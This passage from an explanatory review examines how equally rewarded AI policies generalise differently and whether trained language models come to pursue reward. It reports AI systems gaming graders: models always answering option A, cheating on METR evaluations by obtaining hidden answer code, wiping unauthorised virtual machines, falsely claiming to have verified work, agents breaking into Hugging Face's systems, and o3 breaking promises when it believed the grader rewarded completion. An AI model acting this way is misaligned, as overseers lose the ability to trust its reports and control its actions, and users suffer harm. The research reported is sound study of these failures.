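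When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries of online posts and for helpful replies. The answers that one model scored highest also got much lower scores from models from other pretraining runs. These differences persisted in larger models. Reward models from the same pretraining run disagreed less, so comparing only models that share a starting network hides some of the variation.

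Training a language model against one of the reward models increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty. The language model moved towards answers that its own reward model scored highly, and the other reward models increasingly ranked these answers differently. These are policies for different rewards, not policies with equal return under one reward. But if developers treat the preference data as the specification of what they want, the data determine neither the reward nor the policy.

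Averaging or otherwise combining several reward models helped, particularly when they came from different pretraining runs, but it couldn't remove errors that all the models shared. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused certain formats.

The experiment by Gross and colleagues comes closest to measuring differences between policies that behave identically. They trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate one optimal policy for a taxi that has to carry five passengers without running out of fuel. Of these networks, 82 induced exactly the same Markov chain and always completed all five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine further groups, all of which failed at least some of the time.

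The 82 networks differed in how they ranked the ten input features by importance, but the published rankings are similar. In all 21 networks listed, the same five features take the top five places, with passenger status fifth. Since the method compares ranks, two networks can also count as different when their scores for two features differ only slightly.

The differences were much clearer when the taxi had to complete more jobs. Gross and colleagues took five networks that had behaved identically and calculated the probability that each would finish the longer task.

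| | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Network 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 4 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Network 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With seven jobs, one of the five networks always succeeds and two always fail, although their original behaviour did not distinguish them. An optimal policy still completes every job, so the longer task does not make failure unavoidable. With nine jobs, however, all five networks always fail.

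Gross and colleagues conclude that internal differences show up as different behaviour under shift. Their experiment shows that the networks diverge, but not that the feature rankings predict which ones will fail. They leave the connection between rankings and particular shifts to future work.

Networks trained on reward might differ more than these did. They gather their own experience instead of being shown the correct action for every state, so chance has more influence on what they learn.

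### Inferring a goal from behaviour

People who want to explain an agent often infer what it wants from what it does. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues also work out exactly which ones do. Suppose an observer knows the environment and sees a policy that, in every state, takes every optimal action at least some of the time. The reward functions that fit the policy are exactly those one can construct as follows.

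1. Give each state any number Ψ.
2. Reward each optimal action with the Ψ of the current state minus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state.
3. Give every other action less than this formula would.

If Ψ is zero everywhere in the grid, moves along a shortest route have a reward of 0, all other moves can have a reward of −1, and arriving in cell 9 earns nothing. The optimal policies are the same as before, so an observer can't tell whether the robot is trying to reach cell 9 or trying to avoid wrong moves.

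A robot's mistakes can reveal more about its reward function than perfect behaviour does. Suppose the robot is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to β times the action's value. In cell 2, "up" wastes one move and "left" wastes two. With the original reward and β = 10, the robot makes the first mistake about twice as often as the second. If it is merely avoiding wrong moves, it makes both equally often. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy narrows down the reward function much further than an optimal policy does, leaving mainly the adjustment described earlier, based on a number for each cell.

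This works only if the observer models the mistakes correctly. A trained network may avoid "left" because it happened to sample that move early in training, not because the move is worse. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrators are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

The ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to copy the behaviour in the same environment, because all the reward functions that fit lead to the same actions there. It becomes a problem when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. In the original grid, "right" in cell 2 always leads to cell 3, so no behaviour can show how the robot would value reaching cell 5 after that move. If the floor becomes slippery and "right" sometimes leads to cell 5, reward functions that fitted the original behaviour equally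 well can give the move any value.

They prove that this can happen for every state and action whose consequences change. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the current state and action, but an observer would need a reason to assume that. Watching the agent in several environments should also help, because a reward function that fits its behaviour in one may not fit its behaviour in another.

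Gross and colleagues point out that if policies behave identically but rely on different features, the same behaviour has several equally valid explanations. A correct explanation of how one network works may be wrong for another that behaves the same way.

### What would show that the differences are small

To show that the differences are small, researchers would have to train many policies on the same reward, keep those with equal return, and find that they also behave alike in situations that matter. None of the experiments above does this for a large language model. D'Amour and colleagues used several checks to decide whether a spread between models was meaningful, and researchers could use the same checks to look for evidence that the differences are small.

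One check is to compare how much the models' scores vary on a new test with how much they vary on familiar data. If they vary no more on the new test, it hasn't exposed any hidden differences. Another check is whether scores on familiar data predict scores on the new test. If they do, the models weren't really equivalent, and a stricter requirement on return might remove the differences.

Researchers also have to rule out chance. When D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a skin-disease classifier, accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types than for the test images as a whole. For one skin type, randomly regrouping the images often produced an equally large spread (p = 0.29), so the difference may have been noise. For another, it rarely did (p = 0.03). The same kind of test gave strong evidence that the spread on ObjectNet was not due to chance, so those differences were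 probably real, though small.

Agreement between a few training runs is weak evidence that further runs will agree. If 20 independent runs all produce a policy that spares the vase, the probability that the next run produces one that breaks it could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering this bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs. That is feasible for a mouse in a maze, but developers of large language models can seldom afford to repeat the full training even a few times. Repeating only the last stage is cheaper, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that it would miss much of the variation.

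A more demanding test is to search deliberately for exceptions, as Brindise and colleagues do, by training for the highest return compatible with some unwanted behaviour. If the best such policy falls far short of the optimal return, and training reliably gets closer than that, then the return itself rules out the behaviour and the number of runs matters less. In the grid, this search would immediately find a policy that breaks the vase without losing any return.

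## Whether behaviour outside training can be predicted

Even if equally rewarded policies behave differently in new situations, the differences may depend systematically on training. Someone who knew the reward, the training situations, the network and the order of training might then be able to predict what a policy would do in new situations. Researchers have tested this mainly on small agents in games and mazes, where it is practical to train hundreds and compare them.

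### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case is CoinRun, the example of goal misgeneralisation described earlier, in which an agent runs past the coin to the end of the level. In the original experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on automatically generated levels with a wall next to the coin's usual place, then tested them with the coin in random places.

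An agent that ignores coins still runs into some of them, so one has to compare its score with how often it would hit an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and an agent that ignored coins got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

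"Run to the end" and "run to the wall" describe the agent's behaviour in the training levels equally well. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "keep moving right" describes what it learned better than either. PPO also trains a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so the critic and the policy generalised differently.

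Agents went for the coin far more often in the test when its position was random in only 2 per cent of training levels, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

Other tasks need more variation. Langosco and colleagues started with cheese in the top right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the region where it could appear. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed also differed between tasks in the earlier experiments on minimax regret. Researchers can predict that more variation will help, but so far they have learned how much a particular task needs only by running experiments.

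Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation: training must be varied enough to teach general skills, and some other goal must match the intended one during training but not afterwards. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the conditions don't identify which goal an agent will learn. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, considers whether anyone could have predicted the CoinRun result. It tentatively suggests that the agent learns the simpler goal, because a network needs fewer parameters to encode "go to the end" than "pick up the coin and go to the end". A commenter replies that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. Without a way to measure simplicity, the post's suggestion is hard to apply to less obvious cases, such as whether an agent will follow an object's colour or its shape.

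### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The agent seems to have followed colour because colour is simpler to detect, since it is already present in the pixels, while the network has to compute shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They noticed that the original program shrank the image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

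The researchers then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the green line and others still chose the gem. Both groups mostly still navigated competently.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to the way computers store colour. An image has a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and earns the same reward either way. Suppose it uses the green channel and the background is black. A green line then looks exactly like the line from training, and a red line is invisible. The agent will choose a green line over a yellow gem, as if it preferred shape, and a yellow gem over a red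 line, as if it preferred colour.

If this is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer yellow gems to red lines. They did, but the first preference accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), so other differences between the agents must also matter.

The choice of channel seems to be arbitrary, and the seed can change it. Someone who knew everything about the training process except the seed could therefore, at best, give a probability for each kind of behaviour. Some kinds are rare. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If an average of one run in 512 produces such an agent, a study of 100 runs has about an 82 per cent chance of producing none.

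### The preferences of 298 maze agents

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied the training. Their agents search eight-by-eight mazes for an object. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move gives a reward of −0.1. A run that doesn't reach the goal ends after 200 steps. Each object is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, which gives 12 possible goals.

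The researchers trained one agent on each goal. They then copied each agent and trained each copy on one of the eight red or black goals, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. Another 190 agents trained on sequences that included a distractor, a second object with no effect on the reward, bringing the total to 298.

To measure preferences, the researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never belonged to a goal. Each agent had 100 runs with each of the 276 possible pairs.

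Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between such objects. To test whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as used in chess ratings, so that the difference between two objects' scores determined the probability that an agent would choose one over the other. They fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices on the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's choice in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. This figure measures how consistent an agent is, but it doesn't show that its choices can be predicted from training, because the researchers first had to watch it choose between about 200 other pairs.

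The scores also show how preferences depend on training. Shape usually counted for more than colour, so a simple argument that colour is easier to learn would have given the wrong prediction. There were exceptions. For example, one agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. The cross had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour usually counted for more than shape. The two studies used different networks and images, so even the usual direction of the preference seems to depend on such details.

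An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross.

Early goals could also block later ones. If an agent had already learned to seek a red object of another shape, training it on a red cross strengthened its preference for red but taught it much less about crosses than training on the red cross alone. The order of training therefore mattered when two goals shared a feature, though Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when they shared none. Psychologists have found similar blocking in animals. A rat that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the tone already predicts the food.

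### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training sequence alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates training on those.

1. Describe each object by a list φ with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entry is 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if it doesn't.
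2. Let w stand for the ten numbers, called latent variables, and give each object the value v = φ · Sw. The matrix S controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.
3. Turn the values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a first is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate the first stage of training. Start with the same number w₀ in all ten places and take 100 steps of gradient ascent on p + τ·h(p), where p is the probability of reaching the goal and h is the entropy of that outcome. The entropy term keeps p below 1, since real agents don't always succeed. If there is a second stage, start it with the w that the first stage produced.
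5. Compare the predicted choices with those of real agents, and adjust S, τ and w₀ to reduce the KL divergence between the two.

All the agents share the fitted S, τ and w₀, which contain 57 numbers in total. To predict the preferences of an agent with a new training sequence, one runs step 4 with these numbers and then calculates the agent's choices.

Without a distractor, step 4 has a simple solution. Training changes w in a single direction, Sᵀφ, until the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the limit is about 1.43, which means that the agent reaches the goal 81 per cent of the time when nothing else is there. If the goal g has the value v_g before the stage begins, the value of any other object o changes by

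(1/τ − v_g) · (φₒ · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g)

The first factor is how much is left to learn about the goal. The fraction measures how similar the two objects are for the network.

The fitted SSᵀ makes it possible to work through an example. For simplicity, suppose that all values start at zero and each stage runs until it converges. The features then end up with these values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
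|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

In the second row, the agent has already learned to value red, so the red cross starts its training stage with a value of 0.60. Only 0.83 remains to be learned, and part of that goes to red, so the cross shape gains much less value than it would have from training on the red cross alone. In the third row, the agent learns to value crosses first and keeps most of that value.

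If the maze contains a blue cross and a red plus, the agent trained only on the red cross should reach the blue cross first in 49 per cent of runs and the red plus first in 31 per cent. The agent that trained on the red diamond beforehand should reach the blue cross first in 22 per cent and the red plus first in 61 per cent. Both agents finished training on the same goal, so someone who knew only the last stage of training couldn't have predicted that they would differ.

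### How well the method predicts

In the two hardest tests, Brown and Young predicted the choices of agents trained differently from those used to fit the method. In the first, they fitted it to agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two. In the second, they fitted it to agents trained without distractors and predicted the choices of agents trained with them. The table gives the average KL divergence between real and predicted choices, where zero would be a perfect prediction.

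| Prediction method | One stage to two | No distractors to distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method roughly halves the error of a uniform guess for two-stage agents, although it used no data from such agents. Using only the last stage gives a much larger error, which confirms that early training matters. Ignoring the order of the stages increases the error only slightly. Brown and Young conclude that order explains a fairly small part of the variation, and that their method may not fully capture its effect.

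When fitted to all 298 agents, the method identified the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of pairs, or 79.03 per cent excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures are for the agents used in the fit. But the method did almost as well on agents left out of the fit, with a KL divergence of 0.153 compared with 0.151, so its performance wasn't merely the result of overfitting.

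The remaining error has three sources. Giving each agent its own best-fitting value for every colour and shape would reduce the divergence from 0.151 to 0.125, so better prediction of how training changes the features could remove only about a sixth of the error. Giving each agent its own value for every object would reduce the divergence further, to 0.092, so the assumption that an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values accounts for somewhat more. Most of the error would still remain, because no set of scores fits an agent's choices perfectly.

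The biggest weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that having so many similar training sequences serves much the same purpose as using more seeds. That is reasonable for average effects, such as the strength of crosses, but similar sequences can't show how often a second run of the same sequence would produce a different agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest this could happen fairly often in some tasks. The colours in the newer study may also hide such variation, since none mixes two channels as yellow does.

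The tests used a new kind of training sequence, but the method had already used other agents' choices between the same 276 pairs. If someone added a purple triangle, S would have no entries for purple or for triangles until researchers had watched some agents react to them. The method also doesn't explain why, in the fitted SSᵀ, a cross has a strength of 8.9 and a hollow diamond 1.4. It measures such numbers on many similar agents and uses them to predict the next agent's choices. All the agents also shared one network design, one training algorithm and one type of maze.

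### Starting states that training never used

For a few very simple systems, researchers can calculate behaviour outside training without first measuring other agents. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) studies a controller that must bring a list of numbers, the state, to zero. At each step, the controller multiplies the state by its own matrix K to get the control, and the system multiplies the state by a fixed matrix A and adds the control. The controller is scored by the sum of the squares of all the state's numbers over the whole run, and a lower sum is better. If training uses only some starting states, infinitely many controllers achieve the lowest possible sum from those states, and these controllers can behave quite differently from one another when started elsewhere.

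Suppose the state has two numbers, every training run starts at (1, 0) and lasts two steps, and K is zero at first. Consider two systems:

- If an uncontrolled state stays where it is, every run stays on the line through (1, 0). Training teaches the controller to bring that state to zero, but has no effect on what it does at (0, 1). Started there, it does nothing, and the state never changes.
- If the system swaps the two numbers at each step, the first run goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back. The gradient now affects the control at both states. With a step size of 1/4, a single update produces a controller that takes (1, 0) straight to zero and takes (0, 1) to (0.5, 0), then to zero.

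For the second system, the avoidable cost of starting at (0, 1) is 0.25. A controller that was equally good from (1, 0) but applied no control at (0, 1) would have an avoidable cost of 1. With training runs of ten steps and a suitable step size, the avoidable cost falls to about 0.03.

Starting from (1, 0), the trained controller goes straight to zero and never visits (0, 1). Its behaviour at (0, 1) depends on the first run, before it had learned anything. An observer who knew the reward and watched the finished controller on its training task could not predict this behaviour, but someone who knew the system and the initial K could calculate it exactly.

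Razin and colleagues prove the first half of this in general. If no training run has a component in some direction, the controller applies no control in that direction. Exploration is therefore necessary for good behaviour from new starting states, at least for a linear controller that begins at zero.

The proof also shows that what researchers know about inductive bias in supervised learning does not necessarily carry over to reinforcement learning. In ordinary linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the same rule held here, the controller would apply no control at (0, 1) in either system, but in the second system it does.

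For systems with a random matrix A, the theorem is much weaker. It covers only the first update and requires a tiny step size. With five numbers in the state and runs of five steps, it guarantees an average improvement of about one part in 65 billion. In experiments of that size, full training produced substantial improvement from unseen states.

Razin and colleagues also trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum and steer a simulated quadcopter. At the start of training, the networks applied almost no control, so both machines fell. This exposed the networks to low positions, and after training they performed almost perfectly from starting positions lower than any used in training. The researchers also constructed controllers that did well from the training positions and badly from the new ones, so good performance in training didn't guarantee good performance from the new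 positions. These experiments used exact gradients calculated from a known system, and Razin and colleagues leave gradients estimated from samples to future work.

### Correct answers that are always option A

Language models can also learn something other than the intended task even when the reward is always correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on these questions with GRPO, then tested them on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions.

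Many of the models learned to choose A. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 to 31 per cent, and the share of its answers that were A rose from 26 to 94 per cent. Larger Qwen models kept most of their accuracy. Size alone did not determine susceptibility, which also varied between model families and between runs with different seeds.

Mishra and colleagues say that solving the problem and choosing A earn identical rewards in training, but this is true only for a model that always solves the problem. A model that solves 82 per cent of problems would earn the reward for correctness more often by always choosing A, which earns it every time. So for most models, expected return favoured the shortcut. The advantage was probably greatest in the first stage of training, because the models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't write out any reasoning. A smaller advantage may be why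 some stronger models didn't adopt the shortcut, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

Some models still solved the problems but then gave a different answer. In one example, a Qwen model correctly works out that one juice box costs 2 dollars more than another, which is option D, and then answers A. A language model used as a judge found this kind of mismatch in 66 per cent of the Qwen model's answers. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the written reasoning, found it in only 19 per cent, so the true frequency of mismatches is uncertain.

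Once a model has learned to choose option A, its behaviour elsewhere becomes easier to predict. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A for 77 per cent of 50 questions on subjects such as biology and management, compared with 27 per cent after training with shuffled answers. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and by honest work. It chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This shows that the model chose by the answer's position rather than its content. But this was a single question, and most of the larger models hardly ever chose the harmful option.

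As in the mazes, the effects of early training could persist. The researchers gave the models 200 further updates on questions with shuffled answers, which almost completely restored some models' mathematics scores. But two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84 per cent of questions on other subjects. A developer who checked only the mathematics scores could easily conclude wrongly that the further training had removed the problem.

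Nobody has yet built a method like latent policy gradients for models of this kind. Such a method would need a list of the features the models might respond to. Coloured shapes have only a few such features, but the list for language is unknown. The method would also require measuring many trained models. Developers could measure small models and apply the results to large ones, but this is risky because results in the option A experiment differed between model families, sizes and seeds.

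Behaviour may be hardest to measure in the situations that matter most. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses questions that developers can't include in training because they are too difficult for people to evaluate. Suppose one model reports honestly whether code is correct, and another reports what its evaluators would believe. The two could give the same answers about all the code people can check, but different answers about code designed to fool people. In the mazes, researchers could see which object each agent reached. With code that nobody can check, they would have no reliable record of which answers were honest, and so no data for fitting a predictive model.

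## Whether trained models come to pursue reward

A model that reports what its evaluators would believe is aiming at its score, even if every answer that people can check is correct. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces such models. Turner expected that advanced training would mostly produce other motives, while Mallen and colleagues list reward-seeking as one of three families of motives that can earn the maximum reward. Researchers long argued from thought experiments and small agents, but in 2025 and 2026 developers and outside evaluators published measurements on large language models.

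### Telling reward-seeking from habit

A coding model that special-cases a faulty test may have worked out that passing the test earns reward, or training may have strengthened a habit of special-casing any test that fails. Redwood Research calls the second, rote behaviour reward hacking and doesn't count it as fitness-seeking.

Researchers can distinguish a model that pursues reward from one that has only learned habits by looking at situations where reward and the task call for different behaviour in a way that training never included. A habit covers only cases that resemble the ones that formed it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* therefore treats novel hacks as a sign that a model was looking for ways to score well. But outsiders can't easily judge how novel a hack is when only the developer knows the training tasks.

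The bandit with swapped payoffs, where only the recurrent network changed arms, suggests a cleaner test for language models. Researchers can change what a model knows about the scoring without changing the task. A model that seeks reward should adjust as soon as it learns what now earns reward, while one acting out of habit should continue as before until further training changes it.

A well-meaning model might also follow the grader's criteria in this test, because it takes them as evidence of what the user wants. The test can rule out this explanation only if the new information makes the grader's criteria conflict with what the user or the developer wants.

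A third test, how a model behaves when nobody is scoring it, is the hardest to interpret. A model that cares only about reward and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone is scoring the episode may act exactly as it would in training, because its actions can affect its reward only if someone is. Redwood Research regards the behaviour of reward-seekers in deployment as ambiguous for similar reasons. A habit learned in training may also disappear outside it merely because its usual cues are missing.

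### Cheating on evaluations

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for the software tasks that it completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the evaluation, or using any strategy that the task disallows, as cheating. In one task, the model obtained hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the cheating attempts.

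| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

The cheating rate is also weak evidence about motive. METR believes that the prompts in the evaluation software and the wording of a task influence how often models cheat. If clearer wording would have prevented some of the cheating, misunderstanding explains part of it. A model could also cheat to finish its task, without pursuing the score.

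OpenAI's account of the model in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) fits this last possibility fairly well. It attributes misbehaviour in coding work mainly to overeagerness and to a tendency to assume that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it wiped three others without asking, which seems unlikely to please anyone scoring the work. In another case, the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it hadn't. This false claim would have looked good to a careless grader, so a reward-seeker might have made it, but so might a model with a habit of overstating its results.

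In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and judged in August that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent that wants a high score has good reason to study the scorer, but so does an agent that has learned, over many coding tasks, to look for the tests first. The agents' interest in the scorer therefore narrows the possible explanations but doesn't settle whether they valued the score itself.

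### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on production coding tasks also misbehaved outside those tasks. How the cheating generalised depended on how the training prompt described it, even though the reward was the same.

Two models can cheat in the same way for the same reward, yet behave differently in other situations because only one of them had permission to cheat. The reward function alone can't explain this difference.

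Several accounts of motive can explain why giving a model permission to cheat during training reduces its wider misbehaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues think that training that rewards cheating teaches models to treat the grader's approval as a target distinct from doing the task. Permission reduces the conflict between the two targets, so training does less to separate them. Another explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions resembles the untrustworthy characters in its pretraining text, and may take on their other traits. Permission weakens the resemblance. On this account, the wider misbehaviour is a kind of imitation and doesn't require a desire for reward. Both accounts predict that permission should help, so the effect of the changed prompt doesn't decide between them.

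According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), giving models this kind of permission through inoculation prompting only partly prevents the wider misbehaviour, and models trained with it can still generalise badly.

A model can come to think a lot about its graders without this wider change. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied o3, one of its reasoning models, partway through training and before any safety training. The model reasoned more and more about how someone might score or monitor it, but the researchers found no misaligned behaviour when they ran some of the evaluations from MacDiarmid and colleagues' study at Anthropic. o3 had seldom succeeded in cheating during that part of its training, so this was not a failed replication. The result suggests that successful cheating,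 rather than attention to graders, led to the wider misbehaviour in the Anthropic study.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, designed the most direct test so far of whether trained models pursue reward. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards causally affect its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of an evaluation or a monitor in deployment.

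The simplest way to run such a test is to mention the grader's preference in the prompt. In one trial a user asked o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. o3 answered 4. Other models recognised setups like this as tests, and one decided to side with the user because it thought graders would reward that choice. A reward-seeker can therefore appear not to seek reward if it realises what the test is for.

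The researchers avoided this by putting the belief into the model's weights.

1. They invented a world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. The grader might want list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the language Python, while users want explicit loops.
2. A language model expanded this into about 9,200 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, half of them for each party.
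3. They trained one copy of the model under test on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and counted how often each copy used comprehensions.

If G is the grader, D the other party and f the style, the measure is

gap = rate of f when G wants f and D doesn't − rate of f when D wants f and G doesn't

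A positive gap means the model favours the grader over the other party. The gap would be zero if the model ignored both and negative if it favoured the other party.

An earlier version of the test failed because it used only one party at a time. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support European law, and wrote comprehensions. The later version blocks this inference by giving the two parties opposite preferences.

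The documents describe only what each party wants, never how AI models respond. If they had described responses, a model might have copied the behaviour it read about, and the gap would have measured imitation.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps matched the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and note that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the size of a single gap hard to interpret. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence, since any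 bias in the documents affects both versions.

### The preference for the grader over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints of o3, saved at different points in one training run and again before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law.

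Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, whereas we would expect them to widen too if the later checkpoints were merely better at absorbing documents. The gap in favour of the grader clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but the evidence was mixed on two others, including the most realistic programming exercises.

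The task about promises was also used for a test with higher stakes. In this task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't complete its work without it. This time the documents concerned honesty. In one version, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty |
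|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

The change of belief multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often when it believed the grader rewarded completion as it had before reading any documents. Most of the change therefore came from the other version, in which the model became honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. In that version OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed, so the model was honest despite its developer's supposed wishes. An evaluator who saw only this copy would probably have judged it trustworthy.

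### Whether habits or imitation could explain the gap

A narrow habit could not easily produce these results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, points out that a model can cheat by habit, for instance by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering how anyone scores its work. Such a model has no reason to change its quotation marks when it learns what a grader likes.

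Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat provided a check on this. Both had learned to edit the files that contained their tests. After this training, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer. The gap was measured on the choice between comprehensions and loops, which is unrelated to editing test files, and the documents never mentioned editing them. Training in one kind of cheating had apparently made the models more responsive to graders in general. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster, which is consistent with its larger increase.

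Imitation is harder to rule out. The internet contains many discussions of AI systems that game their graders, and a model that comes to believe it has a grader with firm preferences might imitate those systems. But the four checkpoints of o3 share the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain why the gap grew. The model may have first picked up reward-seeking from text, and reinforcement learning may then have strengthened its influence on the model's behaviour.

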